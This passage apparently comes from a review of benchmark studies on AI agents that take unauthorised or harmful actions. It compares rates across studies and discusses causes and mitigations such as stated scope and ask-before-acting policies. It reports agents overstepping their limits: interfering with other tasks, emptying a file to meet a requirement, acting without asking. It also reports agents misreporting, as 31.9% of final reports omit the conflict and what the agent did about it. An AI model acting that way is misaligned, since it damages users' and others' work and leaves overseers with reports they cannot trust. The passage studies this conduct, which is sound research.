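| Xie and colleagues | 268 conflicts over a shared resource, 17 models | The agent finishes its task and somebody else's task fails | 44.5% |
| *Task Success Is Not Enough* | 201 office tasks, 11 models | Any change the user did not authorise | 15.2% |
| Qu and colleagues | 500 coding scenarios, 4 agent products, 6 models | Any out-of-scope change, or reading sensitive files without permission | 0.2% to 27.7%, depending on product and model |
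| *SNARE* | Coding tasks, 4 agent products | Any unauthorised action | 19.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | 150 coding tasks, 4 models | The agent finishes its task and causes the particular harm | 58.2% |

None of these rates estimates how often agents do damage in daily use. Every task that Xie and colleagues set contains a conflict. Chen and colleagues tested stronger agents only on tasks where weaker agents had already done harm. The stronger agents completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without the harm. Human reviewers rejected 4 of the 25 tasks they sampled from that benchmark. The 1.5% that Lia and Dipta found in ordinary runs may be closer to the rate in daily use, although they counted only irreversible effects.

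The benchmarks are more useful for locating the step that fails. Unclear objectives cause much of the trouble in office work. If a user asks an agent to forward an email and two emails match the description, the agent should ask which one. *Task Success Is Not Enough* reports that models made a change without asking in 38.8% of runs on ambiguous tasks like this, despite instructions to ask. On the other tasks, they made unauthorised changes in 8.4% of runs. The overall rate falls from 15.2% to 7.6% if the researchers count only changes that people outside the organisation can see.

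Stating an agent's permitted scope can reduce out-of-scope actions. Qu and colleagues ran 76 coding scenarios with and without a statement of what the agent was allowed to do. With one model, removing the statement raised the rate of out-of-scope actions from zero to 17.1%. The effect shrank to 2.6 percentage points in the larger set of scenarios, where other features varied too, so the first result probably overstates how much a clear scope helps in general.

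One of Chen and colleagues' examples shows a poor search for alternatives. A user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to another, but only once, even if somebody runs it twice. The agent meets this requirement by emptying the first file. It could have met the requirement without destroying anything by having the script check whether the second file already contained the text.

Referral often fails even when agents notice the conflict. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs, and in 68.5% of those they deliberately interfered with the other task. Of the agents that reported the conflict to the user, 65.6% interfered before the user could decide, and only 19.4% stopped to let the user decide. Some described their actions as routine or reversible. One paused another program's work and called this less destructive, though the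 pause still interrupted that work.

A one-sentence instruction to avoid affecting existing work only reduced the share of runs with damage from 44.5% to 38.2%. The user might not find out about the damage afterwards. When agents had deliberately displaced another task and completed their own, 31.9% of their final reports mentioned neither the conflict nor what they had done about it.

Making agents ask works better, but its effect on task completion varies. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, a policy of confirming before acting cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% for three models, but lowered their task completion rates by 13 to 17 percentage points. OpenHands, the product with an ask-to-continue design that Qu and colleagues tested, showed no such drop. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took out-of-scope actions in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands and in 27.7% in Claude Code, which the researchers ran with its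 permission checks off. Across the three models tested in both products, OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks, 74.8% against 69.9%, though this comparison somewhat favours OpenHands because the researchers left out its runs that timed out.
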